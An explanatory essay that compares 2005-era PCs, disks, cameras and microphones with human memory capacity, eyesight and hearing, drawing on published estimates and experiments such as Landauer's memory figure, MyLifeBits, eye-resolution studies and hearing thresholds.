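A synapse might also store information through its location. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats this as a separate kind of capacity. If a new synapse could grow in any of 1,000 places, its location would add about 10 bits, twice as much as its size stores. But the paper also distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read from the synapses and what a network of neurons can store and safely retrieve. A working brain has to rely on its own signals rather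 than measure each synapse separately under a microscope, and many memories may share the same synapses.

A synapse responds to incoming pulses partly at random, so a single pulse is not enough to distinguish 26 levels of strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to half of all pulses would have to average over about 145 of them to set its size that precisely. One that responds to a tenth would need about 1,300, which takes over 20 minutes at one pulse per second.

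The brain's memory capacity is different from the space needed to describe a brain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, estimates the storage needed for a map of every human synapse, including the identity of the neurons it connects and, in the fuller versions, its position and dimensions. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits, so identifying the two at each synapse takes 74, about 16 times as many as Bartol and colleagues found in the synapse's size. Much of such a map would record where the brain's wiring runs, but only the part that experience can change counts as memory.

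The disk again holds more than the brain if we count neurons instead of synapses. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* repeats Wolff's estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 MB, or about one bit per neuron. Wolff checked it against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which fits on two CDs when compressed. He assumed that the everyday knowledge missing from the encyclopaedia is about equal in amount to the material in it that people don't know. That is a guess, and because the comparison concerns what people know, it cannot show how much their neurons could hold.

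| Estimate | Size | Compared with the 250 GB disk |
|---|---|---|
| Language, Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.6 MB | disk 160,000 times larger |
| Everything a person remembers, Landauer | 125 MB | disk 2,000 times larger |
| Two bits per second for 70 years, nothing forgotten | 370 MB | disk 700 times larger |
| One bit per neuron, Wolff | 1 to 10 GB | disk 25 to 250 times larger |
| Two bits per synapse in the cortex, Hawkins | 8 TB | disk 32 times too small |
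| Whole brain, AI Impacts | 10 to 100 TB | disk 40 to 400 times too small |
| 4.7 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses | 59 TB | disk 235 times too small |

### Which measure to use

Merkle argued for the functional measure. He wrote that the brain is highly redundant and poorly understood, and that the existence of so many synapses doesn't show that all of them contribute to memory. Landauer had avoided this "hardware guessing game" by measuring what people actually retain. Merkle concluded that a machine with human skills might need little more hardware than already existed in 1988, if people knew how to organise it.

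His objection to synapse counts is a good one, because using a count of all synapses means assuming that every one is available for storage. Synapses also process signals, and one that helps to detect edges or keep a person upright may have a precise strength without storing anything the person could recall.

He also thought it significant that the estimates had fallen over time. The mathematician John von Neumann had estimated 10²⁰ bits, estimates based on synapse counts ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and Landauer's was 10⁹. This is weaker evidence because the estimates are of different quantities. Von Neumann's covered all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, most of which leave no lasting memory.

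Landauer's figure is harder to accept as a basis for estimating the hardware a whole person would need. Merkle acknowledged that Landauer had not measured what people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle, or considered working memory. The figure also leaves out whatever a person is born with. Landauer was careful to limit his claim in the title of his 1988 reply to a critic, *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*.

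Landauer also speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain's hardware has far more capacity than the information in it takes up. With AI Impacts' range for the hardware, the ratio of capacity to information is between 80,000 and 800,000. A database is a modest parallel, because finding records quickly by date, place or name requires a separate index for each, and the indexes take up space without adding any facts.

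If Landauer was right, a machine that remembers as flexibly as a person needs more than 125 MB, and whether the disk is large enough depends on how much more. A hundred times his figure is 12.5 GB, which would leave most of the disk empty, but ten thousand times is 1.25 TB, which would need five disks. These multiples are only illustrations, because his suggestion doesn't specify how much spare capacity flexible memory requires.

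So the disk had more room than people's measured memories seem to require, which supports the claim that storage was sufficient for AI, as long as a program could use the space about as efficiently as Landauer's ideal code. But the disk could hold less than people's synapses could, which counts against the claim that it matched the brain itself.

### Finding, generalising and updating

A hard disk finds data by its address, so it needs a block's number to return the contents. People usually start with part of a memory, such as a few notes of a song or the look of someone's coat, and then recall the rest.

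Software can make up for some of this. An index will find every document that contains a given word. It helps less when the cue only resembles the memory, because a program then has to find the closest match, most simply by comparing the cue with everything stored. The reference PC would take about 70 minutes to read its whole disk. But Landauer's estimate of a lifetime's memories, 125 MB, would fit easily in its working memory, and the PC could read that much 48 times a second. If his estimate is right, the PC was fast enough to search them all by brute force.

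It is hard to decide what counts as close. Pixel by pixel, photographs of two strangers in the same chair can be much more alike than two photographs of the same person. For words, one answer is the space of meanings that Mollica and Piantadosi use, since a program that has each word's position can measure the distance between them. At one bit per dimension, the positions of all 40,000 words fit in 1.5 MB, but a person or a learning program still has to work them out.

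Generalising depends on the same thing. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that grammar takes only about 700 bits, less than 90 bytes, yet it lets a speaker work out the structure of sentences they have never heard. A recording of every sentence the speaker had ever heard would take up far more space and wouldn't do this on its own. The researchers think learning so much from so little evidence requires powerful inference mechanisms, and we can't tell how those mechanisms work from the size of what was learned.

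Updating a fact on a disk is easy if it is stored in one place. But when a friend moves house, the old address may be in a contact list, several emails and a scanned letter. A program can overwrite the address in the contact list, but it should leave the letter unchanged and stop using it to determine where the friend lives. To do that, it has to represent what the letter is about and when its information was true.

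People do this easily, but their memories become less accurate as a result. Brady and colleagues cite experiments in which an experimenter's suggestion changed the details of what people remembered seeing, which is a serious problem for eyewitness testimony. A disk returns the same photograph every time, so by the mid-2000s it was already much better than a brain at keeping exact records.

### MyLifeBits

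Gordon Bell, who had led the development of the VAX minicomputer, tried to store a record of his life on a hard disk. In 1998 he decided to do without paper, and a personal assistant spent several years scanning his books, letters, photographs and the logos on his coffee mugs. This effort grew into MyLifeBits, a Microsoft Research project that Bell and Gemmell described in *Scientific American* in March 2007. The system later saved a copy of every web page he visited and recorded his phone calls. A camera around his neck took a picture when its sensors detected a nearby person or a change in the light.

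By 2007 the archive contained more than 300,000 records and took up about 150 GB. Video accounted for over 60 GB, images for 25 GB and sound for 18 GB. The reference disk could have held all of it with 100 GB to spare. The archive was 1,200 times larger than Landauer's estimate for a lifetime of memory, partly because a recording keeps every pixel and every sound, whether or not anyone would remember it. Bell and Gemmell calculated that a terabyte, which then cost $600, would hold everything a person reads, the music they buy, eight hours of speech a day and ten pictures a day for 60 years.

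Storage was no longer the obstacle, but Bell was frustrated that he couldn't make real use of what he had scanned. When the project began in 2001, the available search programs were cumbersome. Bell and Gemmell built a database that stored each item along with facts about it, such as its date, place and subject. Someone who had forgotten what an email said could then search for it by the time of year it arrived.

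To show how far this might go, they imagined a chemistry professor who has forgotten who wrote an article but remembers looking at it during a phone call with a student the previous summer. She searches for documents she opened during calls with students and finds the article at once. This is recall from a partial cue, and it works because the software logged the call and the opening of the document as they happened. If she had remembered only that the article reminded her of another one, the log would not have helped.

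In 2007 people still did much of the organising. Bell and Gemmell wanted software that could turn recorded speech into searchable text, recognise faces so nobody had to label photographs, and distinguish several hundred kinds of document. They expected recording to keep getting easier and called the software to organise the recordings "the bigger challenge".

This fits the optimists' view that computers had enough storage but lacked the right programs, although software that recognises speech and faces also needs processing power.

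Bell and Gemmell describe a study at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge that used the archive to prompt a patient's impaired memory. Every night, a computer showed the patient the camera's pictures in order. The patient remembered the events for more than two months, while reviewing a written diary every night made almost no difference.

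## Comparing a camera with the eye

Estimates of the eye's resolution range from 1 to 576 megapixels. They differ in what they count, which can be the light receptors in the retina, the nerve fibres from the eye to the brain, or the pixels in a picture so fine that nobody could see a flaw in it.

The reference PC has no camera, so this comparison uses two products of the period. The first, the Canon EOS 20D, was a still camera for serious photographers. AnandTech reports that it was released in August 2004 and cost about $1,500 without a lens, nearly twice the price of the PC. *Canon EOS 20D Specifications* lists its largest pictures as 3504 by 2336 pixels, or 8.2 million. The second is a webcam with 640 by 480 pixels, or 0.3 million, which Logitech (2005) announced at $79.99.

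### Receptors, fibres and pictures

Brain's figure of 120 megapixels was a count of rods. *The Role of RPGR and Its Interacting Proteins in Ciliopathies* repeats the usual textbook numbers, over 120 million rods and 6 million cones. Microscope counts are lower. *Human photoreceptor cone density measured with adaptive optics technology* gives averages of 92 million rods (78 to 107 million across individuals) and 4.6 million cones (4.1 to 5.3 million). Rods work mainly in dim light, so cones are the better comparison for a camera in daylight.

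The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, has only about a million fibres. Each fibre comes from a ganglion cell, a neuron in the retina that combines signals from the receptors.

| What one counts | Number | 8.2-megapixel camera | Webcam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rods | 92 to 120 million | 11 to 15 times too few pixels | 300 to 390 times too few |
| Cones | 4.6 to 6 million | 1.4 to 1.8 times as many | 15 to 20 times too few |
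| Optic-nerve fibres | 1 million | 8 times as many | 3 times too few |
| Pixels in a faultless picture, by Roger Clark's estimate | 576 million | 70 times too few | 1,900 times too few |

### Clark's 576 megapixels

Roger Clark, a scientist and photographer, imagined a picture of a square view, 120 degrees on each side, with each pixel covering 0.3 arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full moon is about 30 arcminutes across.

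120 × 60 ÷ 0.3 = 24,000 pixels per side

24,000 × 24,000 = 576 million pixels

This is a sharpness of 200 pixels per degree, meaning 200 image points for each degree of the viewer's field of vision. The unit applies to both cameras and eyes.

*Foveation Pipeline for 360° Video-Based Telemedicine* follows Clark's method and shows where the 0.3 comes from. It starts from a visual acuity of 1.7, or 1.7 times the normal standard, and infers that a person can make out a dark line and a light line that are together 0.6 arcminutes wide. The pair takes two pixels, so each pixel covers 0.3 arcminutes.

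That step may be too generous by a factor of two. On an eye chart, an acuity of 1.0 means seeing strokes one arcminute wide, so 1.7 means seeing strokes about 0.6 arcminutes wide. Each stroke is a single line, not a pair of lines. If Clark's 1.7 is on the eye-chart scale, each pixel can therefore cover 0.6 arcminutes, and the picture needs only 144 million pixels.

Other calculations give different totals for similar reasons. Digital Camera World's *Your eyes are around 124 megapixels. Time for an 8K TV?* assumes the eye can resolve details of 0.7 arcminutes across a view 130 degrees square, which gives 124 million pixels, or 497 million with Clark's two pixels per detail. *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* assumes 120 pixels per degree over a wider view and gets 14,400 by 24,000 pixels, or 346 million. Small differences in the assumed sharpness change the total a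 lot because they affect both the width and the height of the picture.

When Batchelder (2007) repeated Clark's figure in *The eye is 576 megapixels*, one of his readers objected that Clark had applied the sharpness at the centre of vision to the whole view. That is a fair description of the calculation, but Clark had a reason for it. Ravin, in *576 Megapixels?*, quotes Clark's explanation that the eye is "more like a video stream" than a camera taking single frames, and that the brain builds up detail as the eye moves around. The 576 million pixels would fill a picture that someone could inspect part by part, and are more than anyone sees in one glance.

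### The fovea and eye movements

People see sharply only with the fovea, a small pit near the centre of the retina. Its middle contains tightly packed cones and no rods. This rod-free area is about 0.35 mm across and covers just over one degree, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

Ameln, Witten and colleagues (2025), in *In Vivo Cone Photoreceptor Topography of the Human Foveola*, photographed the retinas of 30 living people and found that peak cone density averaged about 175,000 per square millimetre. Even at that density throughout, the rod-free area would hold only about 17,000 cones, less than 0.4% of the eye's total. According to *A Neural Computation for Visual Acuity in the Presence of Eye Movements*, each cone there collects light from a region about 0.5 arcminutes wide and has about two ganglion cells of its own. Further out, many receptors share one ganglion cell,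 so the brain gets a much coarser picture.

People make up for this by moving their eyes several times a second to point the fovea at something new. Even when they stare at one spot, small involuntary movements shift the image across the cones. *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information* reports that these small movements make the signals from the primate retina more precise. In *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola*, researchers corrected the blur from the eye's optics and tested 16 people, who could make out details of 0.34 to 0.48 arcminutes. That is finer than the spacing of their cones should allow in a single still picture, but still coarser than Clark's 0.3 arcminutes, even with better optics than anyone has naturally.

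### Measuring the limit of sharpness

For many years the usual figure for the eye's limit was 60 pixels per degree. It comes from the eye chart, where the letters on the line for normal ("20/20") eyesight have strokes one arcminute (1/60 of a degree) wide, so one pixel per stroke makes 60 per degree. But young people with healthy eyes usually do better than 20/20.

In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured how much detail the eye can see by using a moving screen. A screen can show fine stripes exactly only at its own resolution or at whole-number fractions of it. At other resolutions, the computer has to recalculate the image, which changes the stripes. The researchers avoided this by putting a 27-inch monitor on a motorised track. Moving the screen away from the viewer fits more pixels into each degree of the visual field, so they could set the number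 of pixels per degree to any value they wanted.

Eighteen people aged 13 to 46 viewed pairs of displays, one after the other, and had to say which contained the stripes. A program used their answers to choose the next viewing distance, until it found the finest stripes each person could reliably detect. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree for black and white stripes, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet. Some people reached 120, the limit expected if each cone covers 0.5 arcminutes. Twelve participants then compared sharp text with slightly coarser text, and their limit was about the same as for the stripes.

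So 60 pixels per degree is too low for a picture that has to look perfect. The average of 94 may be a little high for the whole population, since the participants had an average age of 25.5 and most were students or members of the laboratory. At 94 pixels per degree, Clark's 120-degree square would have 127 million pixels, compared with 52 million at 60 pixels per degree.

Ashraf and colleagues also tested people's vision away from the centre. For black and white stripes, the resolution limit fell by a factor of 2.3, to about 41 pixels per degree, at 10 degrees from the centre, and to 22 at 20 degrees. For colours, it fell nearly fivefold in the first 10 degrees.

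These results allow an estimate of how many pixels a single glance needs. In the curve the researchers fitted to their data, sharpness is proportional to 1/(1 + *ke*), where *e* is the angle from the centre in degrees. Sharpness falls by a factor of 2.3 at 10 degrees, so *k* is about 0.13. Dividing the view into thin rings, multiplying each ring's area by the square of the sharpness there, and adding the results gives about 4 million pixels out to 60 degrees from the centre. Choosing *k* to fit the 22 pixels per degree at 20 degrees instead gives about 3 million. A uniform 94 pixels per degree across the same circle would take 100 million.

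The estimate is rough, because the measurements stop at 20 degrees and most earlier studies found lower limits away from the centre. But it suggests that an 8-megapixel camera, which ordinarily spreads its pixels evenly, would have had enough for one glance if it had concentrated them in the middle as the eye does.

### Two cameras at the eye's sharpness

Dividing a camera's pixels by the sharpness required gives the width and height of the view it can cover.

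| | At 60 pixels per degree | At 94 pixels per degree |
|---|---|---|
| Canon, 3504 × 2336 | 58 × 39 degrees | 37 × 25 degrees |
| Webcam, 640 × 480 | 11 × 8 degrees | 7 × 5 degrees |

One eye sees about 155 degrees from side to side and 135 from top to bottom, according to lecture notes from Michigan State University. So neither camera could cover the eye's whole view at the eye's best sharpness. Within a narrower view, the Canon could be sharper than any eye. Its sensor is 22.5 mm wide and covers about 25 degrees with a 50 mm lens, which gives nearly 140 pixels per degree. The image loses some of that sharpness because each pixel records only one colour and a filter in front of the sensor causes slight blurring. Even if it lost a quarter, about 100 pixels per degree would remain.

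The webcam's lens covers 63 degrees, far more than the 11 degrees it could cover sharply. It therefore captures only 10 pixels per degree, or about 13 if Logitech measured the angle from corner to corner. The eye sees finer detail than this even 20 degrees away from where a person is looking.

### Putting the camera on a moving mount

The eye covers a wide view by turning, and a camera can do the same. Logitech claimed to have made the first motorized webcam, according to The Register's *Logitech launches budget digital camcorders* (2003). The 2005 model cost $129.99 and turned 128 degrees from side to side and 54 degrees up and down. This gave it a total view of 189 by 102 degrees, wider than that of a single still eye but not as tall.

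The motors widened the camera's view but did not sharpen the picture. Subtracting the range of movement from the total field of view shows that the lens itself covers about 61 degrees. A 1.3-megapixel sensor is around 1,280 pixels wide, which gives 21 pixels per degree. With the same sensor, a sharper picture needs a lens with a narrower view.

The camera in *Foveation Pipeline for 360° Video-Based Telemedicine* has a moving mount and a zoom lens. Zoomed in ten times, it covers 10 by 5.6 degrees with 1920 by 1080 pixels, or 192 pixels per degree, which is close to Clark's figure. A cheap webcam of 2005 had a worse sensor, but 640 pixels across the same 10 degrees would still give 64 per degree, slightly better than 20/20 eyesight.

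Two small sensors could therefore have matched the sharpness of normal eyesight in 2005. A fixed camera with a wide lens would detect things, and a second camera with a narrow lens would turn towards them. The narrow camera's sharp area, 11 by 8 degrees, would be far larger than the centre of the fovea.

A moving camera would be slow to scan everything. Covering Clark's 120-degree square at 60 pixels per degree takes 180 positions, 12 across and 15 down. At one position per second, this takes three minutes, and anything that moves in the meantime may appear twice or not at all. People look at what matters to them rather than examining their whole surroundings, so a moving camera's usefulness depends on how well its program chooses where to point it.

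Logitech's webcams had a simple program of this kind that looked for two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and turned the lens to follow them. Tom's Hardware's *Webcam Quality Test Shootout* found that the tracking worked most of the time, but the lens could not keep up with someone who moved fast.

### Bright and dim light

The eye's total range of brightness is about nine orders of magnitude, according to *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016). The Canon records 12 bits per pixel, so one picture can distinguish at most 4,096 levels of brightness, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. These figures overstate the eye's advantage within a single scene, because the eye covers its full range only by adapting and can't see starlight and sunlit snow at the same time. The people in Tinsley and colleagues' experiment had to sit in the dark for 35 to 40 minutes before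 they were tested. The pupil contributes little to this adaptation, since opening from 2 mm to 8 mm lets in only 16 times as much light.

A camera can adapt too. The Canon's longest exposure, 30 seconds, is 240,000 times its shortest, and its highest sensitivity setting is 32 times its lowest. Multiplying these by 4,096 brightness levels gives 3 × 10¹⁰, or more than ten orders of magnitude. In practice the range is smaller, because every sensor's own random noise hides signals below a certain level. Long exposures also blur anything that moves. With exposures of a thirtieth of a second or less, the range is about seven and a half orders of magnitude. Adjusting the lens aperture would add one or two more, so overall the comparison between the camera and the eye looks like a tie.

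The eye is very good at detecting faint light. Experiments in the 1940s showed that people whose eyes had adapted to the dark could report flashes of about five to seven photons, the smallest units of light. Tinsley and colleagues tested whether people could detect a single photon. They shone a laser into a crystal that occasionally turned one photon into two. One went to a sensitive laboratory camera and the other towards a participant's eye, so when the camera detected exactly one photon, they knew they had also sent one to the eye.

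Three men in their twenties took part. In each trial they heard two sounds, about 0.8 seconds apart, and said which one had come with a photon. Of the 30,767 trials, 2,420 involved a single photon, and the men were right in 51.6% of these. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18, so this result alone is weak evidence. When the men felt most confident, they were right 60% of the time, which would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand.

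People should be expected to score barely above half even if they can see single photons. The researchers estimated that only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina. Someone who noticed every one of those signals and guessed the rest of the time would be right in 53% of trials. But the experiment was small, and none of the three men had a statistically significant result on his own.

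An ordinary camera of 2005 could not have detected a flash of a few photons above its noise floor, but it had a large advantage over the eye when the scene stayed still. The eye adds up light for only about 0.3 seconds, according to *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*, while the Canon could do so for 30 seconds. It could photograph a night landscape in colours that nobody standing there would see. A webcam taking 30 pictures a second can collect light for at most a thirtieth of a second per picture, about a ninth of the eye's time. Tom's Hardware rated the picture from Logitech's motorised webcam as very good in bright rooms and marginal in dim ones.

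### Speed and colour

The eye doesn't take separate frames, so it has no exact equivalent of a camera's frame rate. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Data Intelligence* (2018) reports that the designers of most screens assumed people could take in 50 to 90 images per second, and that people in some experiments recognised a picture after seeing it for 13 milliseconds. The motorised webcam of 2003 managed 30 frames per second at 640 by 480 pixels, between a third and three-fifths of the screen designers' figure. The Canon took five pictures per second and had to pause after about 23. But its shortest exposure was 1/8000 of a second, which freezes movements that look like a blur to the eye.

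In good light, the Canon and the eye captured colour about equally well. People have three kinds of cone, each most sensitive to a different part of the spectrum, and the Canon has red, green and blue filters over its pixels, so both reduce the light at each place to three numbers. Each of the camera's 8.2 million pixels measures only one of these numbers, and the camera estimates the other two from the surrounding pixels. But its colour is equally sharp across the whole picture, while a person's colour vision worsens quickly away from the centre and mostly disappears in the dark.

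### What the optic nerve carries

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Data Intelligence* multiplies the 260 million receptors in two eyes by 50 images per second to get 13 billion pieces of data per second, though far less reaches the brain.

In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) estimated how much information the retina sends to the brain. They placed guinea pig retinas on an array of electrodes and showed them films of natural scenes, with the kinds of motion an animal sees when it walks, turns its eyes or watches something go by. They measured how much information about the film each ganglion cell's pulses carried. Cells averaged between 6 and 13 bits per second, depending on their type. Adding up all the types gave about 875,000 bits per second for the guinea pig's 100,000 optic nerve fibres.

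A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres as a guinea pig's. Live Science reports that the researchers estimated it transmits roughly 10 million bits per second, the speed of a slow office network. The estimate assumes that human cells carry about as much information as a guinea pig's and that each cell's signals are independent of the others'. Koch and colleagues acknowledged that the signals partly overlap, so the true figure could be lower.

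At 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second, the $80 webcam's uncompressed video comes to 221 million bits per second, as much as 22 optic nerves carry. Yet its picture is much coarser than what a person sees. Most of its data is repetition, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and most pixels hardly change from one frame to the next. The retina removes much of such repetition before the optic nerve. Its ganglion cells respond mainly to differences between neighbouring places or between one moment and the next.

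It makes little sense to compare pixels with nerve fibres, because a pixel holds one measurement of brightness, while a fibre carries the result of a calculation on the signals from many receptors. The Canon has eight pixels for every fibre, but a computer would have to process those pixels to get anything like what the fibres carry. Moravec based his estimate of the whole brain's computing power on how much processing that takes. Pixels and receptors are a better match, since both just measure light.

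*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives two estimates of what the senses take in, Koch and colleagues' 10 million bits per second and Zheng and Meister's figure of about a billion for all the senses together. Much of the hundredfold difference depends on whether one counts before or after the retina compresses the signal. The reference PC's disk would fill up in 33 minutes at the higher rate, but it could store the output of two optic nerves for about 28 hours.

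### Where cameras were ahead

| Measure | Canon still camera | $80 webcam |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness in the middle of the view | ahead, with a 50 mm lens | behind by a factor of 5 to 9 |
| Pixels for a sharp view 120 degrees square | behind by a factor of 6 to 16 | behind by a factor of 170 to 410 |
| Dim scene that stays still | ahead | behind |
| Flash of a few photons | behind | behind |
| Pictures per second | behind by a factor of 10 to 18 | behind by a factor of 2 to 3 |
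| Colour in good light | about level | about level, but coarser |

No single product combined the best entries. The Canon took very sharp pictures but only a few at a time, and the webcam ran continuously but produced poor images. The claim that ordinary cameras had matched the eye was therefore true of photographs but not of the live video a robot would need to navigate.

The webcam may still have been good enough for AI. Its ten pixels per degree is about what a person with 20/120 eyesight sees. That person would have trouble reading a street sign from across the road, but would not be expected to be less intelligent.

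## Comparing microphones and other sensors with hearing, touch and smell

A cheap computer microphone of 2005 covered nearly the same range of pitch as the ear, and a PC could record the timing of sounds more precisely than a person can hear it. But the microphone's own noise hid the faintest sounds. Ordinary PCs had almost no equivalent of touch or smell, and people who claimed that hardware had matched the brain usually left those senses out.

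### Decibels and the threshold of hearing

Sound is a rapid change in air pressure. At 1,000 hertz (vibrations per second), the quietest tone a young person with healthy ears can hear changes the pressure by about 20 micropascals, one five-billionth of normal air pressure. According to Simon Fraser University's *THRESHOLD OF HEARING or THRESHOLD OF AUDIBILITY*, the faintest audible tones move the eardrum by about a billionth of a centimetre, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. If the ear were any more sensitive, it would pick up the random motion of air molecules.

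Audible pressures cover such a wide range that engineers measure them in decibels (dB), with 20 micropascals as the zero point:

level in dB = 20 × log₁₀(pressure ÷ 20 micropascals)

Every 20 dB multiplies the pressure by ten. One pascal is 50,000 times the reference pressure, or 94 dB. Sounds weaker than the reference have negative levels, and some people can hear tones as faint as −9 dB between 2,000 and 5,000 hertz, where the ear is most sensitive. Kurakata, Mizunami and colleagues (2005) found in *Statistical distribution of normal hearing thresholds under free-field listening conditions* that people's thresholds follow a bell curve at most pitches, so 0 dB is a typical threshold rather than a fixed limit.

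### Microphone noise

Even the best microphone produces some noise in complete silence, partly because the random motion of molecules disturbs it. Makers of laboratory microphones state this noise floor directly in decibels, while makers of cheap ones usually give a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the noise with a sound of one pascal. RS's *Condenser Microphone*, a data sheet for a cheap capsule (the part that turns sound into a voltage), specifies a one-pascal test sound.

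Panasonic lists a signal-to-noise ratio of more than 62 dB for the WM-61A, a small general-purpose capsule. If the test sound was also one pascal, or 94 dB, the noise floor is at most 94 − 62 = 32 dB. Panasonic lists 58 dB for the noisier WM-60A, which would put its floor at 36 dB.

The laboratory figures below come from the Danish manufacturer Brüel & Kjær's data sheets *Condenser Microphone Type 4179* and *½″ Free-field Microphone Type 4176*, and from its sheet for the Type 4955. The studio figure is a rough range for good models.

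| Microphone | Noise floor | Noise pressure compared with a 0 dB tone |
|---|---|---|
| Panasonic WM-60A | 36 dB | 63 times |
| Panasonic WM-61A | 32 dB | 40 times |
| Quiet studio microphones | very roughly 5 to 15 dB | 2 to 6 times |
| Laboratory, Type 4176 (capsule alone) | 13.5 dB | 5 times |
| Laboratory, Type 4955 | 6.5 dB | 2 times |
| Laboratory, Type 4179 | −2.5 dB | 0.75 times |

Only the last of these has a noise floor below 0 dB. HBK's *The First Microphones* dates it to 1984, so the technology was old by 2005, but it was never an ordinary product. The claim that "commodity microphones" matched the ear could refer to a capsule for a few dollars or a studio microphone for a few hundred, which differ by about a factor of ten in noise pressure.

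The table makes all the microphones look worse than they are, because it compares their total noise across all pitches with a tone at a single pitch. Noise interferes with hearing a tone mainly when it is close to the tone in pitch. For the Type 4179, Brüel & Kjær give a total noise level of −2.5 dB, but only −16 dB in a band a third of an octave wide around 1,000 hertz.

The same correction lowers the noise figure for the cheap capsule, the WM-61A. If its noise is spread evenly up to 20,000 hertz, a third-octave band around 1,000 hertz contains about 1/87 of the noise power. That reduces the noise by 19 dB, to about 13 dB, which is a little over four times the sound pressure of the quietest tone the ear can hear at that frequency.

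A program could narrow the band further, to about 3 hertz. The capsule's noise would then drop to around −6 dB, and a steady tone at 0 dB would just stand out. The program would need to be given the pitch to check and at least a third of a second of sound, so this method, like the camera's long exposures, works best when nothing changes. The PC's own sound input would also have to be quiet, and many were not.

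These differences matter little in everyday surroundings. A quiet bedroom at night has a background level of around 30 dB, about the same as the capsule's noise, and conversation is around 60 dB. The cheap capsule was good enough for recognising speech across a table.

### Loud sounds and high pitches

The ear's range extends from about 0 dB to about 120 dB, where sound begins to hurt. That is a factor of a million in pressure. The Type 4179 microphone covers 104.5 dB, from −2.5 dB to 102 dB, above which it distorts. The Type 4955 covers 103.5 dB, from 6.5 to 110 dB. Both ranges are about 16 dB narrower than the ear's. The usual 16-bit sound of PCs and CDs distinguishes 65,536 levels, a range of 96 dB. A machine could cover the ear's full range with two microphones, one for quiet sounds and one for loud ones.

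Lowering the Type 4179's noise floor limited its frequency range. Much of a microphone's noise comes from the damping that stops its diaphragm from ringing. Brüel & Kjær made this damping about 40 times weaker, which cut the noise by 16 dB, but the diaphragm then resonated at 7,000 hertz. They added an electronic filter to correct this, and the finished system works only up to about 12,500 hertz.

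Young people can usually hear up to about 20,000 hertz, the same upper limit that Panasonic gives for its cheap microphone capsules. Ashihara, Kurakata and colleagues (2006), in *Hearing threshold for pure tones above 20 kHz*, found that some listeners could hear 24,000 hertz at 88 dB or more, but none could hear 26,000. CDs store nothing above 22,050 hertz, so they miss the top of this range, but this hardly matters because few natural sounds are that loud at such high pitches.

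### Timing and the gap between samples

A common argument holds that digital recording is too coarse for human hearing. A CD stores 44,100 samples per second, or one every 22.7 microseconds (millionths of a second), but people can detect a difference of about 10 microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and the other. According to this argument, a CD must therefore lose timing differences that small.

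The figure for hearing is about right. People use the difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears to tell where it comes from. *Modelling of Human Low Frequency Sound Localization Acuity* (Smith and Price, 2014) puts their accuracy at around one degree for sounds straight ahead. A sound directly to one side reaches the far ear about 600 microseconds late (Carr and MacLeod, 2010, *Microseconds Matter*), so the delay for a sound one degree off centre is roughly 600 × sin 1°, or 10 microseconds. In *Web-based psychoacoustics*, 200 people listening online did less well, needing a delay of about 28 microseconds to be right 75% of the time.

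The mistake is to assume that a recording can only show a delay by moving a sound to a later sample. A delay also changes the values of the samples. Suppose two microphones record a loud 500-hertz tone, and the sound reaches the second one 10 microseconds later. A CD stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. At the moment when the wave in the first channel rises through zero, the second channel is 1.8 degrees behind in its cycle:

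−32,767 × sin 1.8° ≈ −1,029

One channel stores 0 and the other stores −1,029, even though the delay is less than half the gap between samples. For a tone this loud, one step in the stored number corresponds to a delay of about a hundredth of a microsecond.

This works because the samples determine the whole wave, including its shape between samples, as long as the wave contains no frequencies above half the sampling rate. The gap between samples limits the highest frequency a recording can capture, and noise limits how precisely it can record timing. Similarly, Carr and MacLeod point out that animals detect delays of tens of microseconds, although a nerve impulse can last a millisecond or more.

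The two microphones need a common clock. If a PC used two separate webcams whose clocks differed by 50 parts per million, the recordings would drift apart by 50 microseconds every second. A stereo sound input avoids this drift.

### Hearing pitch and timing together

People sometimes cite another experiment as proof that hearing can do what sound equipment cannot. It concerns a mathematical limit on short sounds, which always contain a spread of frequencies:

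spread in time × spread in frequency ≥ 1/4π ≈ 0.08

A note with a spread of 35 milliseconds, for example, must have a spread of at least 2.3 hertz.

In *Human Time-Frequency Acuity Beats the Fourier Uncertainty Principle* (2012, published in a physics journal in 2013), Oppenheim and Magnasco tested how precisely people judge a sound's timing and frequency at once. Twelve listeners heard a first note, then a test note and a much higher note close together in time. They had to say whether the test note was higher or lower than the first, and whether it came before or after the high one. The task got harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each mistake. The researchers then multiplied each listener's typical timing error by their typical frequency error.

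Many listeners had a product of timing and frequency uncertainty below the limit of 0.08. The best, a professional musician, beat the limit by a factor of about 13. An electronic musician judged timing to within 3 milliseconds, using notes with a spread of 35 milliseconds. Oppenheim and Magnasco concluded that the brain cannot analyse sound with a simple bank of linear filters, as many models of hearing assume it does.

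Thekkadath and Spanner (2015), in *Comment on "Human Time-Frequency Acuity Beats the Fourier Uncertainty Principle"*, objected that the limit applies to the spread of the sound itself, not to a listener's errors. They also showed that a standard computer analysis, which splits a recording into short overlapping stretches and finds the frequencies in each, can do the same task. For a two-second recording at 96,000 samples per second, they calculated a product of about 0.000005, more than a thousand times smaller than the best listener's. Their calculation assumes a clean recording. Noise would increase the product, but it could grow a thousandfold and still be smaller than the best listener's.

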